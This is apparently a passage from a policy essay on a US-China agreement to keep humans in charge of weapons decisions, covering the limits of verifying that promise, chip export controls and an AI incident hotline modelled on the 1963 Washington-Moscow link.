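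The promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear launch decisions. It also matches advice from Fujimoto and Benz, who think a country might be safer if it insisted that its rivals keep people in charge of their weapons. But neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is formally involved but may decide very little, and a foreign government couldn't tell.

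Chips remain a source of conflict instead of a basis for joint control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in the week of the summit the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. These rules may slow China's progress, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, and a chip treaty would be harder to enforce with more manufacturers to monitor.

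The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They took another nine years to agree on their first limits on missiles. Missile forces changed slowly, so a limit negotiated over several years could still be useful when it took effect. A limit on AI that took nine years to negotiate would probably apply to systems that nobody used any more.
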